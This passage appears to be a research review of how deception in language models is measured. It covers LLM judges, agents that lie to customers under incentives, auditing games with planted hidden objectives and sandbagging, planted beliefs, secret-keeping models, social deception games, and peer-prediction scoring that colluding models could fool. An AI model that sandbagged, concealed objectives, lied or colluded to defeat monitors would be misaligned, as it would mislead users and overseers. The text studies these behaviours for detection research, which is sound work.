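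Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with real judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

Giving the judge another model's answer as a reference may not help much. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model that receives answers from sources with equal error rates. If the model is more likely to accept wrong answers that it already finds more plausible, it will adopt more errors from a source with similar biases.

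### The Gemini sycophancy audit

Other researchers use a judge from the tested company and then check its judgments against those of outsiders. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as the judge. The judge was also one of the eight models tested, and it received the best score.

Keough had DeepSeek V3 grade 582 of the 8,830 responses. The Gemini judge graded them an average of 0.34 points more harshly on a 1-to-5 scale, so Keough treats the reported sycophancy as an upper bound rather than a product of favouritism. But the study contains no responses from other companies' models, and a Gemini judge could grade every model more harshly than DeepSeek does while still favouring Gemini over its competitors.

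The two judges agreed on 93.3% of verdicts about whether a response had resisted the user's request, but most responses had resisted, which made agreement by chance likely. The judges agreed on all 115 responses to prompts that included a simple instruction not to agree with false claims. In the full study, the Gemini judge decided that 99.9% of such responses had resisted, so two judges who always gave that verdict would have agreed just as often. Without any such instruction, agreement was 85%. If both judges decided that 88% of these responses had resisted, as Gemini did in the full study, they would agree 78% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.3.

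The human check was weak, as Keough acknowledges. The five raters were Keough, three relatives and one other person from the same circle. They didn't know which model had written each response, but they weren't blind to the hypotheses. The judge's kappa with the raters' consensus was 0.78. The plausible range was wide, from 0.42 to 1.00, because the raters considered only nine of the 73 responses sycophantic. The judge missed three of those nine. On the five-point sycophancy scale, the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' was only 0.23.

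The raters also used the scale differently from the models. Responses they scored high for sycophancy usually also got high scores for complying with the request, a correlation of 0.71. The Gemini judge's scores for the same responses were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Three additional judges, two of them from other companies, had correlations of 0.23 to 0.41 on a larger sample.

Keough argues that the distinction between flattery and compliance is therefore not a quirk of one judge. This is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if language models all applied the rubric in a way that people don't, so adding more models can't settle the question. Labels from people who are independent of the researcher and don't know the hypothesis could show whether the disagreement came from this particular panel, though someone would still have to decide which use of the scale is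 correct.

### What blinded people cannot see

Blinded annotators read much the same conversation as the judge. For KnownLieBench, that conversation is enough to decide whether a claim contradicts the policy, but annotators can't see whether the agent believed the claim.

The knowledge check covers only what the company owes the customer. If an agent says a refund isn't available, it contradicts its earlier answer. But an agent that invents a fee or a deadline may be lying or may have misread the policy, and the judge counts both as lies. In about a third of the conversations with emergent lies, the agent told the customer at some point that the owed option was available. Leaving those out lowers the emergent rate from 21.9% to 14.7%, but some of the remaining false claims may concern something other than what the customer was owed.

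In one of the 48 cases where a refusal was correct, GPT-5.5 told a customer that it couldn't honestly say a refund had gone through. It added that the refund should follow once staff reclassified the product as defective, although the system had twice reported that the order was ineligible. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* lists this as an example of deception. Two blinded people could easily agree that the promise had no basis, but GPT-5.5 may have been too optimistic. The case didn't count towards the main results.

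The researchers also looked for signs of knowledge in the activations of two models, using 16 separate scenarios in which the prompt told the model to deny a valid claim. In one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the activations distinguished valid claims from invalid ones before the model replied. The researchers warn that this signal isn't a direct measure of belief.

The control condition is better evidence that most emergent lies weren't simple mistakes. The agents handled the same cases under the same policies in both conditions, and the models with published control results rarely made false claims without the incentive. If misreadings were the main cause, false claims should have been about as common with and without it. The comparison supports the overall finding that the incentive made agents less honest, but it can't show whether an agent believed a particular false claim.

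## Blind audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can train a model to have a particular objective, secret or weakness, then ask other people to find it. In an *auditing game*, a red team trains the model and a blue team investigates it without knowing what the red team did. The trait that the researchers tried to plant serves as the label, so they don't have to infer it from the model's behavior. They set the label before anyone runs a test, so no detector, judge or auditor can influence it. The label can still be wrong, because training doesn't always have the intended effect.

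### Planting an objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a game they ran at Anthropic with a modified Claude 3.5 Haiku. The red team wanted to plant an objective that would make the model do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows that users wouldn't want it. Developers train reward models to imitate human judgements, then use them to score a chatbot's replies during its training.

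The red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and marking down replies that advise seeing a doctor. A language model then wrote documents that described these errors as real, including paper abstracts and company memos. Many of the documents cited an Oxford study that doesn't exist. The red team trained Haiku on the documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five. They also trained it not to admit any of this.

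A model that puts chocolate in an omelette recipe may only have learned a habit. To find out whether it had a broader objective, the red team looked at the five errors they had held back, which the model had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. One was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Reading the documents hardly changed the model's behaviour, but after the second stage of training it exploited the held-back errors substantially more often. Versions that skipped the documents exploited them much less. The effect therefore depended on both stages, as one would expect if the model was using what it had read about reward models to decide what to write.

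In another check, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a new error, such as a fondness for code blocks. The red team then asked about a different article and checked whether the reply included a needless code block. A model that adopts any preference mentioned in its prompt might do this too, so the team repeated the test with articles about the preferences of four other groups, including mathematicians, and measured the difference between the results. This difference was near zero for the original Haiku and rose during the second stage.

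Claude 3.6 Sonnet decided whether replies exploited the held-back errors, so this label depends partly on a judge model. But deciding whether a poem ends with a verse about itself takes much less judgement than deciding whether a reply is sincere. Marks and colleagues also define a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including new ones, and the evidence is strong by that definition.

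### What the four teams knew and found

The auditors knew they were looking for concerning behaviour and its cause, but not what the red team had planted. The organisers planned to let them explore for about a day, then point out the model's habit with poems and ask them to explain it and list other behaviours with the same cause. A correct report had to attribute the habit to errors in reward models and name more than 90% of the 52 behaviours.

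| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Correct |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Correct |
| 3 | Same, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Correct |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 70, without success | Incorrect |

About 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the training data were the invented documents. A team that found them had practically solved the game, because it could then read about the errors or ask the model to list them.

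Team 1 used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into *features* that tend to respond to recognisable topics. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one that also responded to the invented documents. Team 2 found such a feature after a longer search. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies and let the model continue them. The model sometimes mentioned reward models and an Oxford study.

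Team 3 was about to search the data for those terms when it found an invented document through a fictional name, Carlos Mendoza, which also appeared in another part of the training data. The name recurred because the language models that wrote the data tended to reuse the same few names. Marks and colleagues regard this clue as an artefact that would probably not help in a realistic audit.

Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, found fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never identified the cause. Access to the data probably explains the difference, since Team 3 also examined the model only through its outputs in practice. But the teams varied in size and background, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data access.

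Anthropic had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders. On the first morning, an auditor in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team's Californian members had woken up. The organisers then put this auditor and anyone who had seen the solution into a separate team, Team 1. Team 1 was therefore formed because its auditor had already succeeded, and its time of 1.5 hours is that of the fastest person in a larger group. Under the original plan, two of three teams would have succeeded. Anthropic's shorter account, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

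The game also doesn't prove that Team 1 extracted hidden knowledge from the model. When the red team later entered the same sentence into an ordinary search by meaning, which doesn't use the audited model, one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. Sparse autoencoders did have an advantage when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate, because searches using such examples usually failed. But the researchers knew the answer when they ran this comparison, and blind auditors might not have thought to look in the same places.

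### The open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B, together with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same invented documents but replaced the second stage with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The model again exploited held-back errors more often after this training.

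When the researchers trained the model only on examples of high-scoring replies, it generalised worse to the held-back errors. Similar training can therefore produce the intended habits without the broader objective, so researchers need to check for that objective each time. Before the training in concealment, the model explained some of its odd replies by citing errors in reward models, which is further evidence that it had connected those replies to the errors.

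The release lets researchers outside Anthropic try new auditing techniques on a model whose planted objective is documented. When Marks and colleagues asked their own model to write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the results revealed information about the errors. When they asked it to complete a description of the assistant, 11.4% did. Both rates were near zero for the open model. A technique that works on one model may therefore fail on another, even if both have the same planted objective.

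Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and their release makes it harder to run one with this model. Anyone who has read about the model knows its planted objective, and a language model acting as the auditor may have seen it in training data. The open model is still useful for developing tools, but a new blind audit would need a new objective.

### Why an audit needs innocent models

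Anthropic's auditors knew that something was wrong with their model. They had to name a specific cause, so a vague accusation was not enough to succeed. But the audit included no harmless model, so even a method that finds evidence of wrongdoing in every model would have raised no false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models as decoys. A sandbagging model hides an ability by performing badly on purpose, which could make a dangerous model look safe to release. The UK AI Security Institute led the project, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

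The red team supplied five models, two of which were sandbaggers. A sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one task when the prompt contained a password. The password gave no help with the task itself, so the higher score proved that the model already had the ability. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it was made from on any task in the game. The labels were therefore based on test scores, and nobody had to judge whether a model seemed deceptive.

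The decoys were meant to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Oak, one of the sandbaggers, also overused double negatives, so that habit didn't prove that a model was benign.

The blue team gave the probability that each model was sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

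| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one cybersecurity task | 93% | 49% |
| Correct verdicts | | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

An auditor who called all five models benign would have been right about three, which is better than the blue team did in either phase. An auditor who called them all sandbaggers would have been right about only two, but would have had a perfect score without the decoys, and nobody would have learned that the blue team suspected harmless models.

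The blue team mistook Yew's ordinary failures for signs of sandbagging. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that the blue team knew was benign and could compare with every model. The red team had added layers that did nothing except make Yew seem bigger, so the blue team expected it to perform better than it did.

The one correct verdict in the first phase was also partly lucky. The blue team gave a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on the cybersecurity task, which it was. But the team gave a higher chance, 92%, that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, which it wasn't.

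### What the scores say about each technique

The scores can't be attributed neatly to individual techniques, because the blue team combined everything it was allowed to use. It scored one out of five using transcripts, prompting and probes together, although most of its verdicts came from prompting. It scored two out of five after adding training, but it still had its earlier suspicions and never had time to train Yew.

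The blue team had done better in a trial game in which it used only transcripts and prompting. Four of its five verdicts were correct, as it caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. But the red team had made only a token effort in that game, and the benign models had no misleading habits.

In the main game, transcripts gave no sign that Cedar was sandbagging, and they made benign models look as if they were. For example, an AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts listed Baobab's score of 49.9% on some science questions as possible evidence of deliberate calibration, because it was so close to half. Prompting was also unreliable, because benign models often improved as much as sandbaggers did, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task.

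The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Double negatives also caused false positives, and the probes failed to detect Oak's sandbagging.

Training worked best. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a task and checked whether its score on that task rose sharply. Cedar's score did, which led the team to the correct verdict in the second phase. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity task, but in a later test without blinding, training raised Oak's score on that task by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so much of the gain may have been ordinary improvement. Baobab, which was benign, gained ten points on the science questions. A large gain after training is therefore a reason for suspicion, but some benign models will show one too.

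### What five models can establish

Five models are far too few to estimate how often a method works. Even if they had been a random sample, catching one of two sandbaggers would be consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and clearing none of three benign models, as in the first phase, would be consistent with a specificity of up to 71%. In fact, the red team designed the models to mislead this kind of audit, and only one blue team took part. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates.

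To win outright, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. The researchers think it probably exaggerated its confidence to improve its chances of winning, so the percentages are not a reliable measure of how well calibrated the auditors were.

Even a small game can disprove a general claim. Cedar alone shows that careful reading of transcripts doesn't always expose sandbagging, and Yew shows that experienced researchers can build a convincing case against a model that isn't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say the game's main purpose is to find such failures.

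### Whether a planted belief is a belief

The trainers know what they tried to plant, but they still have to check whether the model believes it. If researchers train a model on documents stating that cakes bake at 450°F, it may learn to repeat the figure and still treat 350°F as correct. Recommending 350°F would then be honest, but a label based on the planted fact would count it as a lie. Smith and colleagues object that checking a planted belief requires the same tools as checking any other.

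Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed three kinds of test for this. They compared several ways of planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible claims about recent events to an absurd law of gravity. Their main method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents about a fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They also tried stating the fact in a persuasive prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

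The researchers first tested whether the model used the fact without a reminder. For the baking temperature, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had received the fact through documents or a prompt usually applied it, unless it was one of the most absurd facts. The edited models mostly failed to apply it.

The researchers then challenged the belief in three ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text that contained the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. The model often abandoned beliefs that came from prompts but usually kept those that came from documents, unless the fact was absurd. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also reports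 that special training made models more inclined to believe facts stated in a prompt, but that they still abandoned these beliefs when someone kept challenging them.

These tests don't always agree. One model had learned a false law of gravity, in which the force weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when it had to criticise a text. A single label for this model's belief would be wrong in one of the two settings.

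The last tests used probes on the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one probe on ordinary true and false statements, and it classified most planted facts as true, apart from the most absurd. It also classified facts supplied in prompts as true, even though the model often abandoned those facts under pressure. Anyone who relied on this probe alone would have concluded that the prompts had worked.

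A stricter probe, trained on a smaller Llama model to tell planted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the falsehoods. It missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about slightly earlier events, so these had become hard to distinguish from real knowledge. The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that the probe identified. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that.

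Planted beliefs therefore make reasonable labels if the fact is plausible and the researchers taught it with many documents. Even then, the success rates overstate how clear the results were, because Claude 4 Sonnet graded the answers and the researchers excluded those it rated ambiguous.

### When circularity returns

A planted label doesn't always depend on what the model believes. Anthropic's auditors had to find a cause that the red team had trained into the model. The red team had confirmed that cause by watching how the model behaved in new situations, independently of the auditors' verdicts. The labels used to test a lie detector, however, depend partly on what the model believes, so errors in the tool used to confirm that belief can carry over into the evaluation.

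Suppose researchers try to plant 100 beliefs in a model, which adopts 80 of them, and train it to deny all 100. They use a truth probe to check which beliefs the model holds. The probe detects 60 of the 80 and correctly rejects the 20 that the model didn't adopt, so the researchers keep only those 60. They then test a lie detector that uses the same signal in the activations and catches only the lies about the same 60 beliefs. Its sensitivity appears to be 1.00, but its true sensitivity is 0.75 because it misses the lies about the other 20 beliefs the model holds.

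Suppose instead that they confirm the beliefs by how the model uses them, as with the oven code. If this check also accepts 60 of the 80 real beliefs, but its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the detector will catch about 45 of the 60, which gives the correct sensitivity of 0.75. Researchers who test probes should therefore confirm planted beliefs through behaviour, and those who test questioning should confirm them with something other than the model's answers to similar questions.

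This reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, absurd facts did badly on both behavioural tests and probes. If researchers discard every belief that fails a behavioural test, they may still be left with the beliefs that are easiest for a probe to read.

The sandbagging game has a similar difficulty. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom, who wrote the first draft of the paper, suggest that their sandbagging models probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging. The red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, which may have created a reflex instead of a plan to hide an ability. A deception probe may therefore fail on Oak either because it missed the deception or because Oak wasn't being deceptive.

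Taylor and Bloom also point out that a password-locked model isn't structurally different from an ordinary model whose developers haven't found the best way to prompt it. Both perform better under some conditions than others. Baobab gained ten points from training, and it would have qualified as a sandbagger if a password had produced the same gain.

One proposed solution is to count a model as sandbagging only if it thinks of itself as deliberately underperforming. This label would be closer to what safety researchers care about. But a red team would have to question the model or probe its activations to learn how it sees itself, and the blue team would use much the same methods. The password shows only that the model can do better, but it doesn't rely on any of the methods being tested.

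### Models with secrets and inserted concepts

A secret can be easier to verify than a belief because the model may need the secret to complete a task. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. Some gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction in its prompt, and others gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

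To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that were hard to do without knowing the secret. For example, they asked questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The original models scored at or near chance, while the trained models did about as well as an original model that had the secret in its prompt. This is good evidence that the trained models had the information, whatever they said about it.

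A small language model then acted as the auditor. It received a conversation, general information about the kind of secret, and the output of one technique for uncovering it. When the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply for the audited model to complete, the auditor guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. Most techniques did poorly on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

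As a control for techniques that read activations, the researchers extracted the same kind of information from the original model, which had never learned the secret, and gave it to the auditor. This generally didn't help and sometimes made the auditor's guesses worse. The exception was the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. In the other cases, the auditor's improvement came from something the training had added.

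But the training can add more to the model than the secret. In an earlier version of the study, the training data for the secret word and the user's gender contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the techniques that read them look unrealistically effective on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues then added at least ten times as many unrelated examples and revised their results. The label was correct in both versions, but the first gave the techniques an advantage that they might not have with a secret that arose in ordinary training.

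Testing a technique on several kinds of dishonest model, such as those in the suite Anthropic published in November 2025, can reduce this risk if the developers made the models in different ways. A technique that depends on a trace of one training method should then fail on some of the models made with other methods.

Researchers can also set the correct answer in advance without training the model. In experiments that Anthropic published in October 2025, researchers inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything. They knew exactly which concept they had inserted and when. Trials with no insertion work like the decoys in the sandbagging game, because a model that always reports an unusual thought will be wrong on all of these trials.

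Even a correct answer can be hard to interpret. Inserting the pattern for "ocean" makes a model more likely to write about the ocean regardless of the question, so it may name the concept without noticing the insertion. The evidence is stronger if the model reports something unusual before it mentions the ocean. Researchers should also ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, to check whether the insertion simply makes the model more likely to answer yes.

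## Games and scoring rules that need no label for each statement

Planting a trait gives researchers a label in advance, but only for behaviour they know how to train. Other designs don't need a label for each statement. Researchers can let a lie detector influence something easy to observe, such as who wins a game, and measure how much difference the detector makes. They can also score a model's answers by how well those answers predict the answers of other models.

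### A lie detector for one player

Smith and colleagues propose adversarial games in an appendix to their criticism of existing deception datasets. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes pays off and better liars usually win. If neither player has a lie detector, or both do, each should win about half the games. Researchers then give the detector to only one player. If that player wins more often, the detector gives it an advantage. Researchers can measure this without deciding which statements were lies.

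Over 400 games between equal players, the standard error of the win rate is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/400}$, or 2.5 percentage points. If the player with the detector wins 220 games, its win rate of 55% is two standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Researchers would need 2,500 games to show a rise from 50% to 52% with the same confidence. If the two sides have different tasks, researchers have to measure the baseline win rate instead of assuming it is 50%. With 400 games played with the detector and 400 without it, a rise of five points is only 1.4 standard errors.

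The win rate depends on the players as well as the detector. A player that ignores accurate warnings gains nothing from them. An opponent that knows about the detector may also lie less, which could change the result even if the detector doesn't work. To control for this, researchers could give the other player a sham detector that raises the same number of flags at random, without telling either player which detector is real.

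Smith and colleagues also mention that current models may struggle to lie without a private scratchpad to plan in, but that an opponent that can read the scratchpad will probably spot the lies without a detector. Researchers who test a probe should therefore compare it with reading the scratchpad.

### Detecting the werewolf instead of the lie

In the game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who kill a villager each night. By day, everyone debates whom to vote out. Werewolves have to lie about who they are, while villagers rarely need to lie. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector could therefore learn to recognise werewolves instead of lies.

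Suppose werewolves lie in 70 of their 100 statements and villagers lie in 5 of their 100. A detector that flags everything a werewolf says will catch 70 of the 75 lies, or 93%, and flag only 24% of the honest statements. You could not tell from the win rate that it detects werewolves rather than lies. A villager that knows who the werewolves are can vote them out without knowing which of their statements are false, so this detector might help more than a real lie detector would.

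Smith and colleagues suggest testing the detector on related games or variations of the same game. If researchers change the rules so that villagers also lie in 70 of 100 statements, the same detector will catch only half of the lies and flag half of the honest statements.

### The Among Us sandbox

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduces a text version of the game of that name. Five crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while two impostors secretly try to kill them. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, everyone talks for three rounds and then votes to eject a suspect. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors win by killing enough of the crew or lasting 50 steps. The prompts explain the rules but contain no examples of deception.

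Eighteen models played 2,054 games. Each model received one Elo rating as an impostor (Deception Elo) and another as a crewmate (Detection Elo). As in chess, beating a stronger opponent earns more points. An impostor rated 1,500 gains 16 points for beating crewmates with an average rating of 1,500, and 24 points if their average is 1,700. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the others, but smaller and non-reasoning models were about as good at detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI favours deception over detection.

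The ratings need no labels, but they measure winning, which doesn't always depend on deception. Impostors can win through well-timed kills, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. However, *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study of another game, Hoodwinked, in which stronger models deceived more effectively mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. The team sizes may also explain part of the result. If each team contained several different models, an impostor made up half of its team and a crewmate a fifth. A model's skill would then affect the outcome of a game less when it played as a crewmate, so Detection Elo would vary less between models even if their skill varied just as much in both roles.

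Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did need labels to test probes. GPT-4o-mini was given each player's role, private reasoning and action, then rated the action for lying and for deception. Under its instructions, an impostor who truthfully describes what it was doing isn't lying. However, the paper describes the deception label as "very correlated" with being an impostor.

Probes trained on data from outside the game reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. A detector that recognised only roles would also do better on deception than on lying, because impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. The probes weren't trained on the game's labels, so they can't have learned the roles from them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also report AUROCs above 0.95 for probes tested on the deceptive statement without the reasoning before it. But a prompt that tells a model it is an impostor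 might affect its activations in much the same way as an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers acknowledge that their methods might work by detecting words associated with the two roles.

The game assigns the impostors, so the role label identifies them perfectly, but it doesn't show which of their statements are false. *Lies We Can See* reports that in a separate experiment with the game, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the models deceived mostly by equivocating rather than by telling outright lies. In one example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, an impostor that had killed a player planned to mislead the others, then only suggested that they discuss who had been in which room. A role label would count this suggestion as deceptive, although it contains no lie.

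### Separating the role from the lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to separate roles from lies in the game data they used to train probes. A judge model, given the information each player had, classified each statement as false or not. The researchers then kept equal numbers of lies and honest statements from each side, 1,616 of each in Among Us and 1,673 in Werewolf. A probe that learned only the roles would do no better than chance on these data.

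Players on the honest side rarely lie, so the researchers replayed situations and instructed the model to state a particular falsehood. In Werewolf, these replays produced all of the villagers' lies but none of the werewolves' honest statements. A probe that learned to recognise replays could therefore catch half of the lies with few or no false alarms. The Among Us data reduce this risk, because 1,303 of the impostors' honest statements also came from instructed replays.

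They also used a bargaining game in which neither side is assigned to deceive. Role still predicted lying, since sellers told 2,661 of the 3,477 lies but made 1,510 of the 3,477 honest statements. A detector that flagged every seller's statement as a lie would have a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Researchers who switch to another game should therefore check how well the roles alone predict lies.

### Steering the impostors

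Researchers can also use win rates to test whether they have made a model more honest. Herbster and colleagues had steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty on MASK. They did the same to the two impostors in Among Us, but not to the crewmates. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to about 95% with one method and 80% with another. Nobody had to classify the impostors' statements to measure this effect.

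But impostors that play badly also lose. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried a different kind of steering, and impostors either carried on as before or, with stronger steering, started to hallucinate. Herbster and colleagues say that their two methods cause no measurable loss of ability, but one version of their steering had hurt the same model's exam results. They could check for a loss of ability by steering the crewmates instead. Crewmates rarely need to lie, so if they also start losing, the steering has probably made the model worse at the game.

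### A suspect model before a judge

In February 2026, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI brought together about 25 researchers to discuss how to detect deception. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that one group proposed around 30 ways to evaluate lie detectors and voted on which would be most informative. The highest-rated proposal was a contest, much like an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to do a secret task and another team tries to catch it. The group also favoured social deception games, debates before a judge, and applying the detector to a model's answers to follow-up questions. It gave low ratings to simple transcripts of models told to lie.

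In the debate design, a suspect model tries to convince a judge of something, and researchers measure whether a lie detector helps the judge reach better conclusions. The researchers need a correct answer to each question but no label for each statement in the argument.

If each question has two possible answers and the suspect always argues for the wrong one, a useless detector that always signals a lie will lead the judge to the right verdict every time. The suspect should therefore argue for the correct answer in a random half of the cases, without the judge knowing which, so that such a detector is right only half of the time. The judge should also find the questions hard, because a judge that already knows the answers can't benefit from a detector.

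A better verdict still doesn't prove that the detector recognises lies. If the suspect sincerely believes a wrong answer, a perfect lie detector won't flag it, and the judge may accept it. A tool that checks facts would do better. The debate design can show that a tool helps a judge avoid false conclusions, but researchers can tell whether it detects dishonesty only if they also know what the suspect believed.

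Workshop participants agreed almost unanimously that papers on deception detection should explain how they establish ground truth. The workshop report describes social deception games as settings where the truth about deception is clear, though it is clearer for the players' roles than for their individual statements.

### Scoring answers without an answer key

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted *peer prediction*, a method for encouraging honest answers in crowdsourcing when nobody can check them. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one of them (the target) was to give its answer. The expert then reads the answer of another participant (the source) and estimates the probability again. The source's score is

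$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr(A_t)$$

where $A_t$ is the target's answer and $A_s$ is the source's. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns 0.92 points, using natural logarithms. If it falls to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. The participants take turns as source and target, and the program adds up the scores. The expert earns its own score for giving accurate probabilities.

The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. It assumes that an informed answer helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

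Qiu and colleagues define an honest participant as one that reports its own answer unchanged. If all participants and experts share prior expectations about how the answers relate, no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. Models trained on different data are unlikely to share their expectations exactly. A second theorem therefore allows these expectations to differ within limits, and shows that a participant can gain very little by lying if there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

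The number of participants and experts required can be large. The theorem has one limit on how much an answer can change the probability of another, and another on how much the models' expectations can differ. If there are four possible answers and both limits correspond to a factor of about 2.7, a guarantee with 95% probability that a liar gains at most 0.1 points requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

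### Experiments with weak experts

The main training experiment had only four participants, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and one expert with 135 million parameters. The researchers instructed one of the four to deceive. They used 37,079 questions from 85 fields and withheld the answer keys from the scoring.

They first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of honesty here because the deceptive training had caused the drop.

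In other experiments, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked how well the scores distinguished the two groups. A judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it did better as the size gap widened. The scoring needs no labels, but the researchers had to know which models were deceptive to test whether it worked.

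### Shared errors and coordination

The scoring is less reliable when models agree for reasons other than the truth. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and honest models agree 90% of the time. An expert that predicts this rate accurately raises the probability of a matching answer from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of the other answer to 0.1. The source then gains 0.59 points for a match and loses 1.61 for a mismatch.

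| What the models do | Source and target match | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 90% | 0.37 |
| Only the source reverses its answers | 10% | −1.39 |
| All reverse their answers | 90% | 0.37 |
| All follow the same hidden rule | 100% | 0.59 |

A lone liar scores badly, as the theorems predict. But if all the models reverse their answers, they score as well as if they were all honest. They score even better if they ignore the question's content and follow a shared rule that the expert doesn't know about, because their answers then always match.

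Shared errors cause a similar problem without any dishonesty. If most models have learned the same falsehood, they earn points for agreeing on it, while a model that answers correctly loses 1.61 points whenever the target repeats the falsehood. An expert that recognised the common mistake could predict it from the correct answer and avoid this penalty, but a weak expert may not be able to. Adding models from other companies may not help much, since they share many of the same errors.

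Peer prediction can therefore support the claim that a model has little reason to misreport its answer while the others are honest, but it can't establish that the answer is true. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover only a model that deceives alone, and they offer only initial results on collusion. Collusion may be easiest among copies of the same model, such as the four in their training experiment, because copies could follow the same hidden rule without communicating.
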